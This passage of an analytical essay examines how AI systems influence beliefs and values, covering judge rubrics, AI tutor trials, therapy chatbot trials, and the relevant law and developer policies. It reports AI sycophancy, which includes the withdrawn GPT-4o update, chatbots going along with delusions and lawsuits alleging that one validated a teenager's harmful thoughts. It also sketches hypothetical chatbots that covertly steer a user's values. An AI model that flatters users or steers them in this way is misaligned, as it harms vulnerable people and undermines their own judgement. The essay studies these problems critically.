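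Under this rubric, the ethics teacher and a therapist whose client stops thinking he is worthless both pass, because the student and the client are content with the change. The rubric is therefore an endorsement baseline that relies on later approval. The leader of Adam's community would also pass, since Adam is grateful to him.

The researchers found no cases of actual value distortion in the 1.5 million conversations. They warn that this doesn't mean there were none, because people may regret a change without telling the AI, or may never notice it. Their results on false beliefs, where the rubric did not require regret, support this warning. They found actual distortion in 0.048% of conversations, and most of those users kept believing what the AI had told them, so requiring regret would have excluded most of these cases.

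For false beliefs, the rubric's baseline is the truth as the judge sees it, and the judge is told to rely on its best understanding of scientific and expert consensus. This works for a pupil who learns that vaccines don't cause autism, but less well for Hannah, who wants to believe in God literally. Under the rubric, religious guidance is acceptable as an aid to reflection, but it is a problem if an AI presents a religious framework as literal fact, particularly where the framework overrides medical or financial evidence. If an AI system helped Hannah to believe, the judge would have to decide whether her new belief was false.

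The rules for measuring the potential for distorted values exempt "educational settings". That avoids false alarms about tutors, but it would also excuse an AI lecturer that marks students down for disagreeing. Outside those settings, an assistant does better under the rubric if it asks people what matters to them and leaves the judgement to them. Sharma and colleagues hold that everyone must discover their own values, and compare their view to Carl Rogers's approach to psychotherapy, which tries to restore people's ability to sense and act on their own values. A Rogerian therapist would do well by this standard, but a counsellor who tells a woman plainly that her husband has abused her for years would do badly for making a confident moral judgement, even if it is true and she needs to hear it.

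Moral upbringing fits the framework even less well. Under the framework, children appropriately defer to their parents, and deference is a concern only if it leads to inauthentic value judgements. But a toddler who is learning to share has few values of her own that a new judgement could be inauthentic to.

User ratings were again a poor indicator of distortion. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which people had come to believe something false. Conversations with signs of regret about values or actions received one less often, as expected when people are already complaining.

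### Checking AI judges against human raters

Sharma and colleagues, Yue and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers all used a language model as a judge and compared its ratings with those of people. The results varied widely. For CogManip, 14 trained annotators scored 1,680 conversations, with two people rating each one. After the researchers adjusted for each annotator's scoring habits, the correlation with the AI judge was 0.459. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones, though the researchers call the correlation strong evidence of consistency. The annotators also differed widely from one another. Some gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120, while the judge's totals mostly fell between 20 and 40.

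Sharma and colleagues had one person label 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge in their main analysis, gave the same rating as that person in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The second figure is less informative because each scale has only four levels, so a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Neither figure covers actual value distortion. The researchers could not find a positive example to check that part of the rubric against, so its exemption for moral learning remains largely untested. They also warn that their classifiers sometimes make mistakes, that they studied only one company's assistant, and that they could not follow users across conversations.

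The DeepMind researchers checked their judge on 499 model responses, using 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers and ratings from experts and their own team. They validated it only for public policy, so they did not use it to count manipulative techniques in the finance conversations. They suspect that people may have been learning in those conversations, and without that count it is harder to tell how much of the effect came from learning and how much from pressure. They also note that results from one country may not hold in another, and that they did not study mental health, companionship or romance.

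Even perfect agreement with human raters would show only that the judge applies its instructions as people do. Raters who followed CogManip's rule about shifts would also take points from the pupil who had just understood fractions. A more useful check would test whether an instrument can distinguish between paired conversations that change someone equally, such as an open discussion and a drill in the same political opinion, or good therapy and a session with a therapist who bullies the client. Whoever put the pairs together would have to decide which lessons and sessions were good, but other researchers could read them and disagree with those judgments.

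## AI tutors

Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe a program that orders maths exercises and is useful only because it has an incentive to change what students believe. They also list ways to remove such incentives from other systems. Designers can restrict what a system does, penalise it for influencing people, or make it plan with a deliberately inaccurate model in which its outputs do not change people.

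An AI tutor would teach badly if it planned with an inaccurate model in which exercises don't change students. Suppose a girl has a 20% chance of solving a quadratic equation today, and a week of factorising would raise it to 70%. The tutor would predict 20% whichever exercises she did that week, so it would have no reason to choose factorising over long division. Designers therefore have to let a tutor influence its students, and must decide which changes it may pursue.

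### Knowledge, attitudes and values

For facts and skills, the most useful baseline is the full-information baseline, what the student would believe if she knew the relevant facts. A girl who thinks that x² = 4 has only one solution would then accept that it has two. A lesson that teaches her this moves her towards the baseline, while a lesson full of mistakes moves her away from it. Under a natural-shift baseline, both lessons would count as manipulation. But the full-information baseline covers only what she ends up believing, so a tutor that frightened her into learning the rule would not count as manipulative. This baseline is also less useful in history or economics, where experts disagree about which facts matter.

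Attitudes to learning include interest in a subject, persistence and willingness to ask for help. Facts alone don't determine how much a girl should like algebra, though her own wishes sometimes do. An adult who signs up for lessons because he wants to stop dreading numbers has endorsed the change in advance. The bored twelve-year-old hasn't endorsed a change in his attitudes, and his approval afterwards is no better evidence than his approval of the gambling videos.

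Dependence on the tutor is easier to judge. If students who never had the tutor do better on their own than students who have just lost access to it, the tutor has probably harmed the students who used it, whatever they think of it.

None of the baselines can distinguish teaching from indoctrination when the lesson is about moral or political values. But when the subject is maths, even the natural-shift baseline is useful, because it can screen for effects outside the lesson's content. A maths tutor has no reason to change pupils' views on immigration, so after a year its pupils should hold much the same views as similar pupils who didn't use it. A clear difference would deserve investigation, and good maths teaching alone wouldn't produce one.

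### How much AI tutors teach

Trials of AI tutors have focused on knowledge and skills, and their results depend heavily on the comparison group. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people a practice GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Participants then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos. Afterwards, they took a second test alone.

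AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did. Its difference from human tutoring was −0.58 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.18 to 1.03, narrow enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent. They could not establish equivalence for the verbal test alone. The AI tutors therefore had a clear influence compared with no tutoring, but almost none against a human-tutor baseline like the one Kanwal and Tran suggest.

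*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, an online platform offered a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which an AI model drafted the messages and a human tutor checked each one. Pupils then answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after AI-drafted tutoring, 60.7% after human tutoring and 56.2% after a hint. The advantage over human tutors is uncertain, since its 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points. The tutors who checked the AI's messages edited or rewrote about a quarter of them, so the trial measured the combined performance of the model and a human tutor.

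A good class is a harder comparison for an AI tutor. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave Harvard undergraduates one physics lesson in an active-learning class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that the AI lesson roughly doubled the learning gains on a test taken straight afterwards. Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, called the result "shocking" because the ordinary class was already very well taught (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The researchers recommended using such tutors to introduce difficult material, which would free class time for group work and harder problems.

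Gains in ordinary schools have been smaller. Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly chosen year groups spent their remedial maths sessions on the Khan Academy practice platform with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving answers. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, often with other maths software. Pupils assigned to Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than the others over a school year. Since earlier research found similar gains from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, practice on the platform may explain most or all of the improvement.

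The largest of these trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found a larger effect. The trial included 7,200 students on applied science and maths courses. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to introduce them immediately or a term later. On exams taken without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis by student and 0.26 in the analysis by class. The researchers could not tell which kinds of tool worked best. Part of the gain may also come from better teaching, because an instructor who has just built a simulation of a supply chain may teach supply chains with more care.

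### Students who lean on the tutor

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, tested what happens when a tutor simply does the work, which none of these results shows. The study involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. After a teacher had reviewed a topic, some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others used GPT Base, a plain chat interface to the model GPT-4, and the rest used GPT Tutor, which had the solutions and was instructed to give hints without revealing them. Everyone then took an exam without help.

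During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. A developer who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both tools taught very well.

The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked it that repeatedly, it was right only 51% of the time. But they found that pupils did poorly in the exam mainly because they had relied on it instead of working through the problems, rather than because of its mistakes. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but that would not remove the problem, because pupils can copy correct answers just as easily.

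Pupils misjudged the effect on their learning. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have otherwise, although they had not. Li and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which exam scores rose but course evaluations did not detectably change. Later approval is therefore unreliable even for maths, where an exam can expose the error, and no exam can correct a student who wrongly believes that a tutor did not change her values.

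### Pupils who ignore the tutor

In Tennessee, the difficulty was getting pupils to use the tutor regularly. Although 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat reports that many pupils sent off-topic messages or tried to talk Khanmigo into giving them the answer.

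Younger children used a reading tutor even less. In the trials described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the pupils working without a human helper never opened the program, despite having time set aside for it. Those who opened it averaged two to five minutes a week. Encouragement from human helpers increased use, but it remained low.

Given these findings, tutors seem unlikely to manipulate pupils through long conversations, at least in remedial classes. But the findings also give developers a reason to build tutors that pupils find harder to ignore. In January 2026 Khan Academy began opening Khanmigo automatically on the exercise page. Northcutt and colleagues found that students sent more messages when the AI replied faster, and that in maths more messages were associated with more correct practice and larger gains. Those are correlations, but a developer could easily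 conclude that it should train its tutor to maximise messages, which would recreate the incentive that makes recommender systems suspect.

A tutor that motivates pupils well also needs to recognise when to let them stop. In the UK trial, 44.3% of the human tutors' edits adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil. One tutor described the model asking further about the reasons for an answer while the child wanted to leave. Scoring a system only on learning or time on task would not reward it for respecting that wish, although most good teachers sometimes respect it.

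None of these trials had moral or political values as a main outcome, which is understandable in a study of quadratic equations but leaves the most disputed kind of influence unmeasured. The three chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested shifted people's priorities for a while even when instructed to recommend nothing, so the fact that a tutor doesn't discuss values is weak evidence that it doesn't affect them.

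### Whose aims a tutor follows

Suppose a school's only instruction to an AI tutor is to help with essays. A fifteen-year-old asks for help with an essay on lowering the voting age and mentions that she has been crying over it. The tutor could comfort her or suggest that she talk to a teacher. It could give both sides equal space or tell her which arguments are weak. The school hasn't said which it should do, so its response depends largely on how the model was trained.

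Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, examined such defaults in GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. He asked a panel of 23 experts to rate 48 principles for AI in education, turned the principles into 144 short scenarios, and had the model choose between every pair ten times. Its choices were highly consistent. Where the experts agreed, for example on encouraging critical thinking and tolerating mistakes, the model mostly agreed with them.

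GPT-5.1 favored one side on questions that divided the experts. Seventeen experts answered a final round of questions about emotional support. One wanted AI to provide it directly, eight preferred AI to notice stress and refer the student to a person, and eight thought both had a place. But in GPT-5.1's comparisons, scenarios about emotions won 60% of the time on average, more than any other group. The experts were also divided over whether AI should pass on values or stay neutral, while GPT-5.1 firmly rejected false balance.

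Both contrasts are weaker than they look. Each group of scenarios includes some that go against its principle, so the model may have preferred the emotional ones partly because the bad examples among them were mild. One can also reject false balance about vaccines and stay neutral on abortion. The model was choosing between descriptions in German, not teaching anyone. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat an unspecified aim as neutral.

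Northcutt and colleagues gave their AI tutors little guidance in real lessons and let them decide what to teach, then checked the transcripts for six teaching habits, such as asking students to explain their thinking. Models from the same company had similar scores, and the score ranges for different companies did not overlap. A school that chooses a supplier on price may therefore also be choosing a teaching style.

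The experts' aims could also differ from a family's. When Autenrieth's panel ranked four educational profiles, no one put achievement first and 81.8% put it last, but someone who pays for GRE lessons presumably wants a higher score.

### Children and the adults who decide for them

According to K-12 Dive, Khan Academy's chief learning officer said that 700,000 school pupils used the AI tutor Khanmigo in 2024–25, up from 40,000 a year earlier. An adult who dislikes a tutor's manner can cancel the subscription, but a pupil in a compulsory maths session can only ignore the tutor, as many in Tennessee did.

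Even a pupil's agreement may rest on incomplete information. Everyone in the UK trial gave informed consent to take part, but Oreopoulos and Low write that the platform presented the tutor to pupils as human. An expert approved every message, so the description was partly true, but it withheld the AI's role, which some thirteen-year-olds would want to know about before deciding how far to trust the tutor.

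Someone other than the pupil usually has to give permission for teaching values, and parents and schools may disagree. In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Danish parents who objected to compulsory sex education, but held that the state must teach in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and may not aim to indoctrinate. The Court looked at how schools taught and did not ask what the children would otherwise have believed. A state school that uses an AI tutor to teach civics could reasonably hold the tutor to the same standard. Teachers would then need to read what the tutor tells pupils, because scores won't show whether it presented one party's view as fact.

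A talking toy or companion app used at home has no public curriculum and no teacher checking it. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. But a parent who consents to data collection has not agreed to what the toy may tell her son about God, lying or his father's new girlfriend. If the toy will discuss these subjects, the parent should be able to see and change what it is meant to teach. Parental permission does not make every method acceptable, because a parent could ask the toy to frighten a child into obedience.

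### Designing a tutor that may change its students

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that efforts to reduce manipulation could make AI systems less useful, and gives educational tools as an example. Penalizing an AI tutor for every change in a student's beliefs would certainly make it less useful. Measures that distinguish the agreed lesson from everything else should reduce its usefulness much less.

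One such measure is to declare a tutor's aims, including any attitudes it is meant to encourage. Developers have already specified some aims. The prompts for GPT Tutor and the UK maths tutor specified the problem and the misunderstanding to address. In Li and colleagues' trial, six classes used AI to get students to reflect on why the course mattered to them personally, which is an attempt to change an attitude. But writing an aim into a prompt does not disclose it to the student, and the pupils in Turkey could not see the prompts. It is not yet known whether telling students the aims would affect their learning or their trust.

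Testing students without the tutor is the measure with the best record. Bastani et al., Northcutt et al. and Li et al. all used such tests, and in Turkey the exam showed harm that had not appeared in practice scores. When Khan Academy changes Khanmigo, it checks whether pupils get the next exercise right. One change confined the model to the steps a pupil had already done, which halved how often it gave the answer away.

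A correct answer doesn't show that a student can question what she has learned. If she wrote an essay on the voting age with a tutor's help, a better test would be to ask her a week later, without the tutor, to make the strongest case against her conclusion. A student whose tutor had drilled her in one view would probably struggle, but so might a student who had found the topic dull. The trials above do not report such a test.

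Limits on influence outside the agreed subject are the least tested of the three. Developers already tie tutors to particular exercises, but to check for unintended influence, researchers would need to ask pupils in both arms of a trial about their political and moral views before and after it. The Chinese textbook reform moved students' attitudes by 10–20% of a standard deviation. If researchers assigned pupils individually, they would need about 390 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 20% of a standard deviation, and about 1,570 for a shift of 10%. Assigning whole classes would require more pupils. A trial the size of Li and colleagues' could detect shifts of this size, and the questionnaire would add little to its cost.

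A strict limit would sometimes be wrong. If a girl tells her AI maths tutor that someone at home is hitting her, it should stop the lesson and get an adult. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentoring programme whose rules covered such handovers, barred the AI from supplying answers, and had it concentrate on study strategies and reflection. The researchers concluded that AI can help students manage their own learning under these conditions, and that its value may depend less on the model than on the rules and setting.

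## AI counselling

Nadia, a 27-year-old trainee solicitor, asks a chatbot to help her stop caring whether her father approves of her. He has just rung, as he does every week, to ask when she will retrain as a doctor, and she has been crying since.

Nadia's request is harder to judge than a maths lesson. An exam can show whether a tutor has changed what pupils know, as it is supposed to, but Nadia wants to change what she cares about, and no exam could show whether that change was good for her. A user's wishes may also be part of the problem. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often ask repeatedly whether they have locked the door or offended a friend, and each reassuring answer calms them briefly but strengthens the habit of asking. A chatbot can patiently give them the reassurance they want, even at three in the morning. Nadia is also upset and alone, so she is less likely than usual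 to notice if the chatbot is steering her.

### Agreeing with the user and steering her

Suppose the chatbot agrees with everything Nadia says. She writes that her father has never loved her, and it replies that her feelings are valid and she deserves better. By spring she has stopped answering his calls and is as miserable as before. If the baseline is the user's initial preferences, this chatbot does not count as manipulative, for the same reason that the one that feeds Charlie's self-contempt does not.

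Suppose a different chatbot praises Nadia whenever she puts herself first and changes the subject whenever she speaks fondly of her father. By spring she sleeps well, thinks family duty is a superstition and thanks the chatbot for its help. The chatbot would pass a test for manipulation based on her later approval. It would also pass one based on a symptom questionnaire, because she does feel better.

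Correcting one of these faults can make the other worse. If a developer tells the chatbot to challenge users more, it has more chances to steer them, and if the developer tells it to respect their views, it agrees with them more. The value shifts in Rahman and colleagues' experiment showed that steering can happen without a plan.

Developers have already produced an overly agreeable chatbot by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Those ratings record whether users approve of a reply when they read it.

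### Trials of therapy chatbots

Therapy chatbots can reduce symptoms, at least when professionals supervise them. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, which composes its own replies instead of following a script. The trial, run at Dartmouth College, included 210 US adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks with daily prompts and could continue for four more without them. The others joined a waiting list.

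Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported an average 51% fall in depression symptoms among Therabot users, but people on the waiting list improved too. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire fell over eight weeks by 7.93 points among Therabot users and by 4.22 points on the waiting list. The chatbot therefore accounts for about 3.7 points, less than half of the fall. Its advantage over the waiting list was 0.79 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.63 for concerns about weight, which are sizeable effects.

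Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that no generative AI system was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

Trials published in 2026 have used larger samples or tougher comparisons. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues) compared a chatbot with both face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list. In Mexico, *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez) tested an app that combines a chatbot with a mood diary and exercises. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring) studied an online course of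 cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in which either a language model or a human therapist commented on each person's homework.

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Main result | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 US adults with clinical symptoms | Waiting list | Depression fell by 3.7 points more (scale 0–27) | Staff read replies after sending |
| Shoshani and colleagues | 995 distressed students in Israel | Group therapy; waiting list | Anxiety fell by about 2.2 points more than in either group (scale 0–21); no difference in post-traumatic stress | Support team on call day and night |
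| Angelucci and colleagues | 1,964 distressed women in Mexico | Access six months later | Mental health better by 0.29 standard deviations | Professionals reviewed some conversations |
| Hlynsson and colleagues | 263 adults with social anxiety | Human feedback; self-help; waiting list | No significant difference from human feedback | Psychologist checked each message before sending |

In the Israeli study, the chatbot reduced anxiety more than group therapy led by human therapists. PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* notes that group therapy did no better than the waiting list at reducing anxiety, so on that measure the chatbot outperformed a treatment that wasn't working.

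The social anxiety course offers a better human comparison, since treatment clearly outperformed the waiting list. However, the trial stopped early, with 263 of a planned 480 participants, and the researchers could not rule out that AI feedback was worse by more than the margin they had set. It is encouraging that the psychologist who checked the AI's messages never changed one, although comments on homework in a fixed course leave less room for error than an open-ended conversation.

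Hlynsson and colleagues also misled some participants about who had written their feedback. Participants' beliefs about its source had no detectable effect on their symptoms, and reported negative effects did not differ between AI and human feedback. Everyone had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them, and an ethics authority had approved the plan. A therapist who misled a client this way without such an agreement would face serious consequences. When the researchers offered to reveal the true source, only about 20% of participants wanted to know.

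Other results are less favourable. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. Both chatbots reduced depression more than assessments alone did, with no significant difference between them. The therapeutic design may therefore add little, though a trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested the app Wysa on 76 patients waiting for therapy from Britain's National Health Service, 30 of whom dropped out. Depression scores improved by 2.62 points with the app and 2.59 without it.

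A review that pooled 20 trials of generative chatbots found a small benefit for depression (0.21 standard deviations) and no statistically significant benefit for anxiety. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the benefit for depression became uncertain under a stricter calculation. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people beyond three months or reported much about safety. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots helped university students more than no treatment did, but not reliably more than another active treatment.

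These trials mainly measured symptoms and well-being, so the version of Nadia who now thinks family duty is a superstition would count as a success in any of them.

### Delusions, dependence and the courts

A chatbot's agreement is most dangerous when a user has lost touch with reality. In a 2025 study of whether language models could replace therapists, Jared Moore and colleagues gave chatbots messages from imaginary clients, including one who said he knew he was dead. Some replies went along with the delusion, probably, the researchers thought, because of the models' tendency to please. Newer models may do better on such obvious prompts. A delusion that builds up over weeks of conversation is harder to test for, because each message may differ only slightly from the one before.

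Nobody knows how often chatbots make delusions worse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With hundreds of millions of users, even 0.07% is a great many people, but the estimate doesn't show how many of them would have become ill anyway. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that lists 22 types of harm from mental health chatbots. According to the review, it remains unclear how often chatbots are sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, and how this affects users.

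Users mostly report positive experiences. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of about 270 people, 80% found conversations with chatbots helpful. About 11% reported bad experiences, including sycophancy and feeling misunderstood. But a survey like this misses harm that users don't recognise, and someone whose chatbot confirms his delusions may well rate it as very helpful.

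Dependence is easier to study, since researchers can count hours of use. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

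In the Mexican trial, most women stopped using the app but kept the benefits, which is nearly the opposite of dependence. In the first week 82% of the women with access used it, but fewer than 10% were still active at six months. Extending access from three months to six raised use by 39% without further improving health. Women with access were also 35% more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that users learned habits early and kept them up. They also point out that a company selling subscriptions earns little from people who get better and leave, so it has a reason to prefer clients who stay.

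Courts are now considering some of the worst cases. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most harmful thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot repeatedly directed him towards help. According to Tech Policy Press, eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The cases depend on what the chatbot said and what the company did about known risks, although lawyers will also argue about what would have happened without the chatbot.

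### What the law asks of AI therapy

The counterfactual baseline in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is one of several conditions for the ban on manipulative techniques. The techniques must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. To act against the chatbot that steered Nadia, a regulator would have to show that its selective praise was manipulative and that losing her closeness to her father was a significant harm.

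In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed an exception to the ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act for systems with "approved therapeutical purposes" whose users had given specific informed consent. This exception does not use a baseline. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accepted that some treatments depend on persuasion, but warned that a company might escape the ban by mentioning therapy in its terms of service. They wanted a licensing scheme for therapeutic AI.

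The final Article 5 leaves that clause out, so the exception for treatment appears only in Recital 29. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create an exemption by itself. Recital 29 also concerns mental disease, so it may not cover Nadia, who is miserable about her father but not ill.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. They may feel unwell and stressed while they quit, but the guidelines do not treat this as significant harm, because it is temporary and the long-term benefit to health outweighs it. A smoker might never have quit without the chatbot, so the counterfactual condition could well be met. The chatbot is lawful because stopping smoking is good for people, which few would dispute. It is much less obvious that caring less about her father is good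 for Nadia.

Illinois is one of several American states that regulate who may offer therapy. Under its law of August 2025, only licensed professionals may do so. They may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but it may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. A professional must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. It might therefore allow a chatbot to guide Hannah towards faith, though it would forbid the chatbot from treating her for depression.

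Other states are less strict. In June 2025, Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI systems can provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. In October 2025, California passed one law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and another prohibiting AI systems from implying that they hold a healthcare licence.

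The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet approved a generative AI product for a mental health condition. None was among the 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices it listed in September 2026, according to Moen's *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (2026). In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before and after they go on sale. *The Parallel Consultation* reports that the American Psychological Association advises against relying on generative AI for treatment and recommends chatbots only as a supplement to a qualified therapist.

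These rules rely on consent, professional standards and the purpose of a system. An official can check a licence or a consent form before anyone is harmed, but nobody can check how Nadia would have felt about her father without the chatbot. Even so, a licensed therapist can steer a client, and a company can sell much the same conversation as "wellness" or "companionship" instead of "therapy". Its users may then get fewer protections than patients, even if they are just as unwell.

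### What developers say about influence

Most people who confide in a general chatbot fall outside any therapeutic scheme, so much depends on the rules its developer sets. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Spec, faithfulness is the foundation, and models should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest signal of what that person values.

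Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on how a model influences people. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason, and may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, it should take this as a warning sign. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help the person find other support.

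The disclosure rule works well for the chatbot that steers Nadia, because the chatbot could hardly tell her that it changes the subject whenever she says something kind about her father. But a model can apply the rule only to influence it recognises. The reflection test is an idealised endorsement baseline, so it raises the usual question of who decides what Nadia would endorse.

OpenAI's starting point gives a quicker answer to her message, since she has said plainly what she wants. "Ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, and a caring response might include more questions before any help. Neither company's rules settle whether an instruction typed in tears is good evidence of what she values. Both documents describe intended behaviour, so developers have to test whether a model behaves that way in its fortieth conversation with the same unhappy person.

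### Nadia's request

A responsible system would first find out whether Nadia is safe. If her father threatens her or controls her money, or if she is thinking about suicide, she needs help from a person before she needs advice about Sunday phone calls.

It would then ask what she means. She may want to stop lying awake after his calls, which would be relief from a symptom. She may want to stop making career decisions to please him, which she could do while still hoping he will change his mind. Or she may want his opinion to stop mattering to her altogether, and only this would change her values. Her message fits all three, and a chatbot that took it literally would aim for the biggest change when a smaller one might be enough.

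A wish she has had since university also deserves more weight than one that began an hour ago, so the chatbot could help her get through the evening and raise the question again on Wednesday. It should ask about sleep, appetite and work too. If she is depressed, her father's disapproval may seem unbearable mainly because everything does, and her feelings about him may change once she recovers.

Suppose that on Wednesday she says she wants to be able to hear him criticise her job without losing a night's sleep, and to keep speaking to him every week. The chatbot can write these goals down where she can see and change them. It can explain each technique, such as rehearsing a call, before using it, and ask what she would miss if she stopped caring about his approval. It can also encourage her to talk to her sister, who knows him.

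Two months later Nadia sleeps well but no longer takes her father's calls. The lost calls are a failure by the preferences she wrote down, but not by her present contentment. The chatbot should show her what she wrote and ask what has changed. She may have a good reason, perhaps that he hangs up whenever she disagrees with him. She may also notice that her reasons are phrases the chatbot used. This check relies on her judgement, which the chatbot has been influencing for two months, so it would be safer if someone else sometimes read the conversation, with her permission.

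A licensed therapist treating Nadia would be responsible for deciding whether she was depressed, would probably discuss difficult cases with a supervisor, and could lose their licence for serious misconduct. When she uses a general chatbot, it is unclear who has these duties. The company may say that it offers conversation, not treatment, and Nadia can't supervise her own care. It is also unclear which professional standard would apply, since therapists disagree about how far they should let their values influence treatment.

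That disagreement is more serious for a chatbot because it reaches more people. A therapist who thinks adults owe their parents little may influence a few hundred clients over a career, and those clients can find another therapist with a different view. A popular chatbot with the same leaning would bring it to every user who complained about a parent. The company can also replace the model halfway through Nadia's two months, and she may not be able to tell whether the new one leans differently.
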